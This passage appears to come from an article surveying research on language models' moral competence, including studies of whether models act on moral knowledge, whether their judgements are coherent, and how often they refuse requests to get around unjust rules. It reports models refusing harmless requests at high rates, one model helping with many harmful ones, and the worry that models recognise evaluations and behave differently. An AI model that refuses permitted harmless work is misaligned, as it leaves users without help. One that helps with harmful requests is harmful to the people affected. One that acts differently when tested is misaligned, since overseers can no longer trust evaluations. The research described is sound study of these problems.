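Arnold and Scheutz's complaint about action also still applies. Only two of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues put models in interactive situations where one choice led to another. The research agent in MoReBench only writes about bending the rules and doesn't act. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them. He notes that people who want to behave better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy.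 Snoswell and colleagues similarly believe that current models understand morality far better than they act on it.

One of the two interactive tests, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), used text-based games in which researchers had labelled actions as moral or immoral. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature summary by Lazar's research group, MINT, reports that using a language model's moral knowledge to steer the player reduced immoral behaviour by 39 per cent without making the player worse at the games. This suggests that designers can connect moral knowledge to conduct, but the connection isn't automatic.

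Lazar's group has also tested a decision chatbots make every day, whether to help a user. In these cases the user wants to get around an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule, and helping would harm nobody. The researchers also included requests that a model ought to refuse. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests and many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two kinds better, though they also refused too often. He blames the models' training rather than a lack of ability. If he is right, a model could explain well why a rule deserves no obedience and still refuse to help anyone break it.

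His group also checks whether a model's judgements fit together. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, with each statement in a set giving a stronger reason to choose it than the one before. One set might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. They then asked models to choose between each statement and the same unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the number of lives goes up. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, compared with 10 per cent for a model with only its initial training. Lazar thinks coherence is essential for trusting a model in situations unlike those it trained on, because otherwise its past judgements are a poor guide to its next one.

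Older models had a similar gap between their general values and their judgements of particular cases. MINT describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which the values the models endorsed on a questionnaire explained at most 10 per cent of the variation in those judgements. People's values explained more of the variation in theirs, but still only 17 to 38 per cent.

Lazar's group wants to extend the test of refusals to cases where users want to evade the orders of plainly illegitimate regimes. Lazar expects trouble with evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.
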